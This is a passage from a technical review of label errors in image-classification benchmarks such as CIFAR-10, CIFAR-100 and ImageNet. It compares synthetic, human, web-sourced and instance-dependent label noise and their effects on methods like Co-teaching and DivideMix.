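Only a fifth of the labels flagged in CIFAR-10 were actually wrong, so the human check was essential. The counts in the last column are much smaller than the error counts because the workers often disagreed, or saw both classes or neither in the image.

These rates are minimums, since nobody checked the images the program didn't flag. On ImageNet, experts reviewed a sample of those images and found problems with 16% of the labels, so Northcutt and colleagues put the true rate closer to 20%. Much of that figure comes from images that show both the labelled object and another one. Excluding those images, the experts' results imply an error rate of about 9%.

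A second estimate for CIFAR-10 does not depend on a program's flags. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected about 51 human votes for every test image, a dataset they call CIFAR-10H. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, reports that the most common vote differs from the recorded label for 0.8% of the images. Some of those recorded labels may still be right, because the images are tiny and voters can make mistakes.

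### Do corrected labels change the rankings?

Overall, they do not. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet networks and found the benchmark's conclusions largely unchanged after they removed the errors.

The networks ranked very differently on just the images with an agreed correction. NASNet, a large network, was first of 34 on the original labels of these images and 29th on the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Large networks had evidently learned to reproduce the annotators' mistakes. The corrected images make up 2.9% of the ImageNet test images with an agreed label. If they made up 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. On CIFAR-10, the small VGG-11 would overtake VGG-19 if the share rose by five percentage points.

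This result has two limitations. The CIFAR-10 comparison uses only 18 images, so a single image changes a network's score by 5.6 points. The way the images were selected also favours some networks, because an image has an agreed correction only if the network used for flagging had already predicted the right class. On ImageNet that network was a ResNet-50, and ResNet-50 rose to second place on the corrected labels, which is consistent with this bias.

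### Are the gaps between methods larger than the errors?

On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, the forward-correction results of Feng and colleagues and of Zhang, Li and colleagues differ by 2.9 points, which is several times the share of doubtful labels, but the 0.3-point gap between Feng and colleagues' result and DivideMix is not. On CIFAR-100, the four-point gap between Sheng and colleagues and Taha and colleagues is smaller than the share of test labels in doubt, which is 5.85%.

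Doubtful labels also account for a growing share of the remaining errors. *XMix* (2026) reports 97.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10% asymmetric noise, which leaves 240 errors, and up to 54 of those could come from doubtful labels. Without added noise, the best classifier Guo tested on CIFAR-10 disagreed with 0.8% of the labels, the same share as the human majority.

An accuracy gap between two methods can be real even if it is smaller than the test set's label error rate. For example, random errors in the CIFAR-100 test labels would shrink a true gap of 4.0 points only to about 3.8.

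Test-label errors that resemble the training noise do more harm, because a network that has learned the noise is marked correct when it repeats them. For example, one of the corrected CIFAR-100 images shows a crab that was originally labelled "lobster". Standard asymmetric noise also changes crab to lobster if the classes in each superclass are in alphabetical order.

Suppose all 585 doubtful CIFAR-100 labels were of this kind, and that method A predicts the wrong recorded class for 40% of these images and method B for 10%, with both predicting the true class for the rest. These images would put A about 1.8 points ahead of B on the original labels and about 1.8 points behind on corrected labels, so correcting the labels would shift the comparison by 3.5 points. This is close to a worst case, since many natural errors will not match the class map, but the shift is nearly as large as the gap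 between the two methods above.

There is good evidence that networks often reproduce natural label errors. In Guo's tests, a typical CIFAR-10 classifier predicted the incorrect label for about half of the mislabelled test images. It would almost never do so if the errors were random.

ImageNet shows the effect on whole scores. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the validation set and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. On the images that show at least one ImageNet class, the new labels raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, from 72.5% to 77.6%. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels, went from 91.3% to 91.4%. The gap between them fell by five points. (The new labels accept any of several objects, so part of the rise comes from more lenient marking.)

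### The training labels contain mistakes too

Researchers inject noise into training labels that are already partly wrong. Let N_ik be the probability that the original annotators labelled an image of true class i as k. If the program then applies T, the image ends up with label j with probability

Σ_k N_ik T_kj.

The real transition matrix is therefore the product NT, and T is only the part that the experimenter added. Nobody has measured N for the whole CIFAR training sets. If their error rates equal the confirmed rates in the test sets, exclusive symmetric noise gives:

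| Nominal noise rate | Wrong labels, CIFAR-10 | Wrong labels, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 5.9% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 10.6% |
| 20% | 20.4% | 24.7% |
| 40% | 40.3% | 43.5% |
| 80% | 80.1% | 81.1% |

The difference between the nominal and actual noise rates is negligible on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it matters at low rates, where a nominal 5% means that more than a tenth of the labels are wrong. The matrix given to a method as "the true T" is therefore also slightly wrong, and the "no noise" column of a results table reports results on data that already contains some label errors.

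Natural errors in training labels can measurably reduce accuracy, even without injected noise. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) expected ImageNet's training labels to have the same faults as its validation labels. They trained a strong network on nine tenths of the training set, used it to predict the labels of the remaining tenth, and repeated this for every tenth. They then removed the roughly 10% of images whose label did not match the prediction. A ResNet-50 trained on all the images scored 82.5% on their reassessed validation labels after 90 epochs and 81.6% after 900. When trained on the filtered images, it scored 82.8% after 90 epochs and 83.3% after 900. The decline with longer training on the full set is consistent with the network memorising natural errors, although the filter also removes hard images that are correctly labelled.

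### Images with no single right answer

The transition matrix assumes that every image has one true class. In a 32-by-32-pixel photograph it can be impossible to tell whether an animal is a cat or a dog, and an ImageNet photograph of a desk may show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse.

The votes in CIFAR-10H measure the first kind of ambiguity. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) scores each image by how far the votes depart from its recorded label. Most images are clear, with more than 80% of the test set scoring below 0.1. The paper also finds that as classifiers become more accurate, the images they still get wrong tend to be the more ambiguous ones. Comparisons between strong methods therefore depend increasingly on images whose recorded label is partly a matter of opinion.

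The vote shares can replace the single test label as a soft target. Suppose 60% of people call an image a cat and 40% call it a dog. Two networks that both put "cat" first have the same accuracy, but their cross-entropy differs:

| Network's output | Loss against the label "cat" | Loss against the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 cat, 0.01 dog | 0.01 | 1.85 |
| 0.60 cat, 0.40 dog | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The confident network scores better than the other one against the single label but worse against the soft target. Peterson and colleagues also propose a measure based on a network's second choice, which does not affect ordinary accuracy.

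A soft target built from human votes also tests whether a method for handling label noise has kept the injected noise out of its predicted probabilities. A network that has learned the noisy probabilities under 40% symmetric noise gives a clear photograph of a cat a probability of only 0.6 for "cat". It still classifies the photograph correctly, so its accuracy doesn't suffer, but its probabilities don't match the votes of people, who all see a cat.

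Images with several objects need a different remedy. Beyer and colleagues had a set of networks propose labels for each ImageNet validation image. They kept the original label if all the proposals matched it. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged whether each proposed class was present. Beyer and colleagues then combined the answers and discarded the images left without a label, leaving 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. Their measure, ReaL accuracy, counts a prediction as correct if it matches any of the image's labels.

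The original labels score only 90.02% on ReaL accuracy, and the best networks of 2020 already scored slightly more. Among the weaker half of the networks, each one-point gain in accuracy on the original labels came with a 0.86-point gain in ReaL accuracy, but among the stronger half it came with only 0.51 points. Part of the difference came from networks predicting which object the annotators had named. In images labelled "desktop computer", a perfect observer who named one of the visible objects at random would match the label about 30% of the time, while two of the leading networks matched it 71% of the time.

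A multi-label target would change little on CIFAR, where adding votes would be more useful. The workers who checked the flagged images saw both classes in none of the 54 CIFAR-10 errors and in only 20 of the 585 CIFAR-100 errors.

### New tools for finding wrong labels

Developers usually test new error detectors on injected noise. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks that have already memorised 99% to 100% of their wrong labels, when the loss is no longer a good guide to which labels are wrong. The method records which parameters an image's label affects during training, but not how strongly. It compares this pattern with the average pattern of each class, then relabels the image as the closest other class and recomputes the pattern. If the image fits better under the new label, the method flags it.

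They report AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random right one. With 40% asymmetric noise, the detector's AUC was 0.992 on CIFAR-10 and 0.935 on CIFAR-100, while confident learning scored 0.919 and 0.691. Confident learning also needed four extra training runs.

*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes another detector. At every epoch, the detector measures the network's uncertainty about an image, makes that value positive if the prediction matches the label and negative if not, and adds it to the image's total. Mislabeled images tend to end with strongly negative totals. On skin-lesion photographs with symmetric noise, the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right, was 50% at 10% noise and 84% at 50% noise, compared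 with 34% and 44% for confident learning. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026), which looks for outliers among a network's internal features, also reports finding more errors than confident learning.

Detecting injected errors is easier than finding the real ones in a benchmark, mainly because injected errors are so common. In *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026), 96% of one detector's flags on CIFAR-10 were right when 40% of the labels were wrong, but only 46% were right when 5% of the labels were wrong. The 46% figure and the detector's overall accuracy imply that it flagged about 6% of the correct labels. If it caught the same share of wrong labels and flagged the same share of correct ones in the CIFAR-10 test set, where 0.54% of labels are known to be wrong, only about 8% of its flags would be right.

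Natural errors are also harder to spot individually. Li, Fan and colleagues tested their method on labels from single CIFAR-10H voters. The method found 39% of the wrong labels on images where at least 90% of voters chose the true class, but only 11% to 18% on more ambiguous images.

In the same study, confident learning flagged 4.6% of the uncorrupted CIFAR-100 training labels. These flags count as false alarms, though some of the labels are probably wrong.

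### Who uses the corrected test sets?

Few researchers use the corrected labels. Volkov and colleagues write that most work still uses the original 2012 ImageNet labels, and Li, Zheng and colleagues treat the original CIFAR-100 labels as the truth. One likely reason is that results on new labels cannot be compared with a decade of published results on the old ones. It is also unclear which correction to adopt. Guo found that the two full relabellings of ImageNet agree for only 86% of images on whether the original label is right.

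Researchers can avoid that choice by reporting two scores, one on the original labels and one on corrected labels. Comparing the two would show whether a method's lead depends on the images with doubtful labels. For CIFAR this requires no new annotation, because Northcutt and colleagues have published their corrections.

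## Do results on synthetic noise hold for real labelling errors?

The broad pattern holds for real labelling errors, which also make networks lose accuracy and memorise wrong labels. But the size of these effects differs, and a method that beats ordinary training under one type of noise can do worse than ordinary training under another.

### What both schemes leave out

Symmetric and asymmetric noise both assume that, within a class, every image is equally likely to be mislabelled.

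People make more mistakes on some images than on others. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Honda Civic and the Honda Accord, which look alike from the side but not from the front, so people will confuse them mostly in side views.

When labelling errors are concentrated on hard images, they can change what a network learns even if the transition matrix stays the same. Suppose a quarter of the cat images are dark and blurred, and annotators label 65% of those "dog" but only 5% of the rest. Overall, 20% of the cats are labelled "dog", but among the dark, blurred ones most are. A network can then learn the general rule that dark, blurred cats are dogs, without memorising individual images.

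### Human labels for the CIFAR images

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the CIFAR training images again. Comparing the answers with the original labels shows which ones are wrong. For CIFAR-10, 747 workers took part and three of them labelled each image. The researchers rejected only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern, so ordinary carelessness stayed in the data. They published the result, CIFAR-10N, as several sets of labels:

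| Set | Label used for each image | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | Majority vote, or a random pick if all three differ | 9.03% |
| Random 1, 2 and 3 | One worker's answer | 17.23%, 18.12% and 17.64% |
| Worst | A wrong answer, if any of the three workers gave one | 40.21% |

Building the "Worst" set requires knowing the true labels, so it does not represent what an annotation project would produce. For CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each image by choosing one of 20 superclasses and then a class within it. Workers chose the wrong class for 40.20% of images and the wrong superclass for 25.60%.

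These labels make it possible to check the standard asymmetric map for CIFAR-10. The shares below come from Random 1:

| Change in the standard map | Share of the class | Opposite change |
|---|---|---|
| truck → automobile | 13% | 10% |
| cat → dog | 11% | 8% |
| deer → horse | 8% | 2% |
| bird → airplane | 2% | 3% |

The workers did confuse trucks with automobiles, cats with dogs, and deer with horses, but they rarely mistook birds for airplanes. They also labelled automobiles "truck" almost as often as the reverse, a change the standard map never makes. The map's five changes (the four in the first column and dog → cat) account for only about a quarter of the wrong labels in Random 1. The other errors are spread thinly over many pairs of classes, and Wei and colleagues describe the human matrices as a mixture of symmetric and asymmetric noise.

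The CIFAR-100 map is further from human behaviour. It keeps every error within a superclass, whereas well over half of the human errors crossed into another superclass, although the workers' superclasses differed slightly from the original ones. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, one wrong label was more common than the right one, which violates the condition that most guarantees for noisy labels depend on. Some of the errors are debatable. Workers often chose "man" for a photograph of a man holding a flatfish, where the official label is "flatfish".

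### Do human errors depend on the image?

Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image. If they had erred independently and their errors had depended only on the class, about 43% of the images would have at least one wrong label, and about 30 of the 50,000 would have the same wrong label from all three workers. The actual figures were 40% and about 240, so the errors were concentrated on fewer images than expected. Some of those 240 are probably mistakes in the original CIFAR-10 labels.

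Wei and colleagues formally tested whether human label noise differs from class-conditional synthetic noise. They divided each class into five groups of similar images, using the internal features of a network trained on clean labels, and counted the human labels in each group. Then they generated synthetic noise from the same overall noise matrix and measured how far the human counts were from the synthetic ones. For comparison, they measured how much the synthetic counts changed when they repeated the grouping.

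The human labels differed far more, with a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶. This overstates the evidence, because the test pooled ten repetitions that used the same human labels. Tested separately, all ten classes except automobile still differed significantly. On CIFAR-100N, only about half of the classes did, but each group there has about 100 images, so the test could easily have missed real differences.

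### The same matrix, but different images

The same design shows how much image dependence matters for training. Wei and colleagues trained the same 34-layer network on the human labels and on synthetic labels drawn from the same matrix. The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent, with the human labels first:

| Method | CIFAR-10, Random 1 | CIFAR-10, Worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.0 / 91.0 | 77.7 / 86.7 | 55.5 / 56.7 |
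| Forward correction | 86.9 / 91.7 | 79.8 / 86.9 | 57.0 / 56.9 |
| Co-teaching | 90.3 / 91.0 | 83.8 / 85.7 | 60.4 / 59.6 |
| ELR | 91.5 / 90.7 | 83.6 / 81.9 | 58.9 / 60.0 |
| DivideMix | 95.2 / 95.6 | 92.6 / 93.6 | 71.1 / 71.8 |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary training scored six points lower with one worker's labels than with matched synthetic noise, and nine points lower with the Worst set. Wei and colleagues also found that networks memorised human errors more readily than synthetic ones, which they attribute to annotators mislabelling misleading images. The nine-point gap probably overstates the effect in practice, because the Worst set gives a wrong label to every image that any of three people mislabelled.

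The ranking of the methods also changed. Ordinary training beat Co-teaching by one point and ELR by nearly five on synthetic noise matched to the Worst set, but trailed both by about six points on the human labels. A researcher who had only the synthetic results might have dismissed two methods that are useful on human errors. However, DivideMix came first in every column, and on CIFAR-100 the two types of noise gave nearly the same results.

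### Mislabelled images from the web

Jiang and colleagues studied labelling errors from a different source, image search. They used Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 ImageNet classes, and Stanford Cars, which has 196 car models. They searched Google for images of each class and asked three to five people whether each image's label was correct, collecting about 800,000 answers on 212,588 images. They then replaced original training images with wrongly labelled web images at ten rates from 0% to 80%. For comparison, they added exclusive symmetric noise to the labels of the original images at the same rates.

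These are the results for ordinary training from scratch on Mini-ImageNet. Each cell gives the best clean accuracy during training, then the final accuracy:

| Wrong labels | Symmetric noise | Web noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1 / 72.8 | 70.9 / 68.5 |
| 20% | 63.0 / 58.0 | 68.3 / 60.3 |
| 40% | 56.9 / 43.5 | 64.5 / 54.7 |
| 60% | 44.6 / 26.0 | 57.6 / 49.0 |
| 80% | 25.9 / 14.0 | 48.8 / 39.8 |

Web noise did much less damage than synthetic noise. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because mislabelled web images still resemble the class they are labelled as. At most noise rates, accuracy also fell less after its peak, and on Stanford Cars it hardly fell at all. Early stopping therefore helps less with web noise.

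Noise-robust methods also helped less against web noise. The researchers' own method, MentorMix, trains on blends of images and favours those whose labels look correct. It recovered 13.5 of the 16.2 points that ordinary training lost at 40% symmetric noise, but only 1.5 of the 6.4 points lost at 40% web noise. The researchers conclude that web noise is less harmful but harder to overcome.

Web noise differs from symmetric noise in more than the pattern of errors. It replaces some of the original photographs with web images, whereas symmetric noise keeps them all. Many of the web images belong to none of the dataset's classes, such as the flies among the "ladybug" results. Rolnick and colleagues found that randomly labelled images from outside the classes did only about half as much harm as mislabelled images from inside them, so the presence of these images could by itself explain part of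 the gap. Jiang and colleagues checked that the switch to web photographs was not responsible. When they built the whole training set from web images, accuracy varied across noise rates about as little as before.

Real errors did more harm than synthetic ones on CIFAR-10 and less harm on Mini-ImageNet, but the two studies made different comparisons. Wei and colleagues held the transition matrix fixed and changed only which images had wrong labels. Jiang and colleagues compared web errors with symmetric noise, so the types of confusion changed too. Whether real noise does more harm than synthetic noise depends on the source of the real noise and on which synthetic noise it is compared with.

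### Generating errors that depend on the image

Human labels are expensive and their noise rates are fixed, so researchers have also tried to simulate instance-dependent noise, in which the matrix T is a function T(x) of the image x.

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*, describe a widely used generator:

1. Draw a separate flip rate for each image from a bell curve centred on the target rate, with a standard deviation of 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1.
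2. For each true class, draw a table of random weights, with one column for each possible label.
3. Multiply the image's pixel values by the weights for its class, which gives a score for each label.
4. Ignore the true class, convert the other scores into probabilities, and scale these so that they add up to the image's flip rate.
5. Draw the label. The true one has a probability of 1 minus the flip rate.

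The generator uses the image only to determine which wrong label it may get. The flip rate is random, so a blurred photograph is no more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one, and the generator misses the main way in which human errors depend on the image. The choice of wrong label is also arbitrary, because the weights are random. Ma and colleagues criticise the method for this, saying that its errors may not resemble those of human experts.

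The noise can still be severe. Each score is a sum over thousands of pixel values, so one wrong class usually receives nearly all of the probability of a wrong label. At a target rate of 40%, about one image in six has a flip rate above 50% and is therefore more likely to get a wrong label than the right one.

The "parts" in the title refer to Xia and colleagues' correction method, which builds T(x) for each image by combining matrices for recurring visual parts. Some assumption like this is necessary because noisy labels alone cannot distinguish label noise from ambiguity in the image. If an image would be labelled "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40% of the time, it could be a clear cat with a 40% flip rate or an ambiguous animal with no label noise.

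Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, use imperfect classifiers in place of human annotators. They split a dataset into five parts. They train and assess a pool of classifiers, called raters, on a clean training set and a clean validation set. The raters then label a second training set and a second validation set, which researchers use for the experiment. Each image in these two sets gets its label from one rater picked at random. The fifth part, the test set, keeps its original labels. Weaker raters produce more noise, and their errors fall on images that are hard for a classifier. However, the raters use up about half of the training data.

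With the same share of wrong labels, rater noise tended to be harder than random flips on two-class tasks and easier on tasks with more classes. The two-class result agrees with Wei and colleagues' findings. With two classes, each image has only one possible wrong label, so the noise types differ mainly in which images they affect.

### How close are the simulations to human labels?

Gu and colleagues compared their noise with CIFAR-10H, the collection of about 50 human votes for each CIFAR-10 test image. They used total variation distance, which for one image is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of label probabilities. It is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. Only about 4.8% of the human votes were wrong, so the researchers increased the weight of the wrong votes until the error rate matched that of the raters. The last row of the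 table is not from their paper, but follows from the error rates:

| Labels compared with the adjusted human votes | 13.0% errors | 21.7% errors | 52.4% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | 0.207 | 0.335 | 0.787 |
| Class-conditional noise with the raters' matrix | 0.196 | 0.320 | 0.766 |
| Rater noise | 0.180 | 0.301 | 0.742 |
| Correct labels, no noise | 0.130 | 0.217 | 0.524 |

Rater noise was the closest of the three simulations to the human votes, but only by small margins, and perfectly clean labels would have been closer than any of them. If 13% of the votes for an image are wrong, the correct label is at a distance of 0.13 from those votes. A simulation can be closer than that only if its errors often match the human ones, on the same images and with the same wrong labels. At the highest rate, even the "human" votes are mostly a product of the reweighting.

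### Labels from degraded images

In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) produce label errors by making images harder to classify rather than by using weaker raters. They degrade each image with, for instance, blur, fog or low contrast, at one of three strengths. Four different models then classify the degraded image, and the answer of one model, picked at random, becomes the label. Low contrast may hide the details of a dog's fur and snout, for example, so that it looks like a black cat. The researcher knows what caused such an error, which is rarely true of human mistakes. The benchmark has 45 settings for CIFAR-10, 30 for MNIST and 15 for Adult, a table of census-style records.

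Islam and colleagues define noise transition heterogeneity, or *nth*, to measure how much the noise varies within a class. For each image, they take the label probabilities from the pool of models, subtract the average probabilities for its class, and sum the squared differences. They then average these sums over all images. Suppose one cat has probabilities of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and another has 0.3 and 0.7. The class average is 0.6 and 0.4, so each cat contributes 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, and *nth* is 0.18. If both cats had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the class average would be the same but *nth* would be zero, as it is for all class-conditional noise.

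All 45 CIFAR-10 settings had a positive *nth*, but any variation between images makes the value positive, so its size is more informative. The value often rose with mild and moderate degradation, then levelled off or fell when the images became so poor that the models gave similar answers for all of them.

The researchers then trained networks on the original, undegraded images with these labels, and compared the results with those for the rater noise released by Gu and colleagues:

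| Source of the labels | Wrong labels | *nth* | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters, low noise | 10.8% | 0.088 | 84.4 | 85.6 | 69.2 |
| Frost, mild | 10.1% | 0.070 | 85.0 | 86.8 | 71.9 |
| Raters, medium noise | 19.4% | 0.121 | 79.1 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| Snow, moderate | 19.4% | 0.127 | 78.9 | 84.3 | 67.6 |
| Raters, high noise | 47.8% | 0.152 | 63.3 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
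| Low contrast, severe | 47.3% | 0.140 | 59.1 | 42.8 | 45.2 |
| Random pixel noise, moderate | 49.2% | 0.171 | 60.6 | 44.9 | 45.8 |

At low and medium noise rates, the source of the labels made little difference. At a rate of nearly 50%, Co-teaching scored 65.8% on rater noise but only 42.8% and 44.9% on the two sets from degraded images. Ordinary training scored 63.3% on rater noise and about 60% on the other two sets. Tests on rater noise alone would have shown Co-teaching to be slightly better than ordinary training and missed that it can be about 16 points worse.

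### Why did Co-teaching fail?

Islam and colleagues attribute the failure to small-loss selection, which treats low-loss examples as correctly labelled. They argue that a wrong label from a degraded image can be easy to fit, because it matches what the degraded image seems to show. They also point to "attractor classes", which collect wrong labels from many other classes. With random pixel noise, the share of images labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24.1% of those images were frogs. With low contrast, the share labelled "cat" rose by 19 points. The largest rise under high rater noise was 8 points, for "truck".

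These figures imply that about half of the wrong labels in the pixel-noise set were "frog". A network trained on that set soon learns to give "frog" a high probability for many kinds of image, so wrong "frog" labels have a low loss. Correct labels from classes that lost many images to "frog" can have a higher loss. Small-loss selection then keeps the wrong labels and discards the correct ones, while ordinary training still uses both.

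The attractor classes are the more convincing part of this explanation. In the results above, the networks trained on the original images, so the wrong labels did not match anything visible in them. When the networks trained on the degraded images instead, Co-teaching did much worse for low contrast (22.1%) but no differently for random pixel noise (44.7%).

It is also unclear whether instance dependence causes the failure. The low-contrast labels had a lower *nth* than the high rater noise, yet Co-teaching did 23 points worse on them. An attractor class is a pattern in the transition matrix, so class-conditional noise with the same matrix might cause the same failure. The study did not include that control, which Wei and colleagues had used.

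The DivideMix results are also doubtful. The method scored about 15 points below ordinary training with only 10.8% rater noise, whereas Wei and colleagues measured 95.2% accuracy for it with 17% human noise. The training sets here were smaller, but that should affect every method, so the settings probably did not suit DivideMix.

Islam and colleagues acknowledge that a different pool of models could produce different attractor classes and that they trained noise-robust methods only on CIFAR-10. They also report that their labels are closer to the CIFAR-10H votes than rater noise is, with a distance of 0.486 for severe low contrast compared with 0.742 for the high rater noise. This comparison is not valid because Gu and colleagues calculated the 0.742 against the reweighted votes. Against the original votes, with 4.8% errors, the distance for those raters could be at most 0.524 + 0.048 = 0.572.

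### A test on medical images

Ma and colleagues compared ten methods for handling noisy labels on seven medical datasets, four with injected noise and three with natural errors. For the three with natural errors, they trained on the noisy labels and tested on labels from experts. DRTiD contains photographs of the retina that community health workers graded for diabetic eye disease. Kaggle DR+ covers the same disease, and CheXpert consists of chest X-rays with labels that a program extracted from written reports.

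The table gives the average accuracy over the last five epochs. PathMNIST contains images of bowel tissue, and DermaMNIST contains images of skin lesions. For the instance-dependent noise, Ma and colleagues used Xia and colleagues' random flip rates but took the wrong labels from a trained classifier's predictions.

| Dataset and noise | Cross-entropy | Co-teaching | Symmetric cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
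| PathMNIST, symmetric 50% | 52.3 | 82.8 | 58.8 |
| PathMNIST, instance-dependent 50% | 56.5 | 86.5 | 56.2 |
| DermaMNIST, instance-dependent 20% | 80.0 | 73.1 | 77.4 |
| DRTiD, natural | 46.4 | 38.3 | 56.0 |
| Kaggle DR+, natural | 65.6 | 62.4 | 65.9 |
| CheXpert, natural | 37.1 | 35.3 | 40.5 |

Co-teaching beat ordinary training by 30 points on PathMNIST under both types of injected noise, but it did worse than ordinary training on all three datasets with natural errors. Symmetric cross-entropy did better than both on those three datasets, although it had helped little or not at all on PathMNIST at 50% noise.

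The natural errors are not the only possible cause, because the datasets also differ in size and class balance. PathMNIST has about 90,000 training images in classes of similar size. DRTiD has 1,600, and in all three natural datasets some classes are much rarer than others. Co-teaching also did worse than ordinary training on DermaMNIST, where the noise was injected but the class sizes were very uneven. It discarded every correctly labelled image of two rare classes early in training and ended with an accuracy of zero on both. An image from a rare class tends to have a high loss because the network has seen few like it, so small-loss selection treats it as mislabelled.

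Injected noise can therefore reveal this weakness on a realistic dataset, but not on MNIST or the CIFAR datasets, because their classes are equal or nearly equal in size.

### Should researchers keep the simple schemes?

The main argument for symmetric and asymmetric noise is that researchers can set the noise rate and the transition matrix. CIFAR-10N offers human errors only at rates of about 9%, 18% and 40%. Ma and colleagues kept symmetric noise in their benchmark because it is controlled and widely used and allows fair comparison, but they left it out of their tests on classes of uneven size because they considered it unrealistic.

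Synthetic noise is also useful for testing theory. The guarantees for robust losses and loss correction largely assume that noise does not depend on the individual image. An experiment that meets this assumption can show whether a method fails because its theory is wrong or because real data violate the assumption. These two explanations are hard to separate with human labels alone.

More complicated noise is not necessarily more realistic. The generator of Xia and colleagues depends on random weights, rater noise depends on the choice of raters, and noise from degraded images depends on the pool of models. The noise may therefore differ more between two papers that report "40% instance-dependent noise" than between two that report 40% symmetric noise.

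The ranking of methods can reverse between synthetic and real label noise. On CIFAR-10, Co-teaching did worse than ordinary training under matched synthetic noise but better on human labels, and the opposite happened on medical images. A ranking from symmetric or asymmetric noise is therefore weak evidence about which method to use on a naturally mislabelled dataset. Jiang and colleagues also warn that methods that do well on synthetic noise may not work as well on label errors from the web.

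Because human labels for CIFAR are public, researchers can easily compare real noise with controlled synthetic noise. They can train a method on CIFAR-10N, calculate its transition matrix, and train again on synthetic noise drawn from that matrix. If the method does well on the synthetic labels but poorly on the human ones, the likely reason is that people mislabel some images more often than others in the same class, while the synthetic noise treats all images in a class alike.
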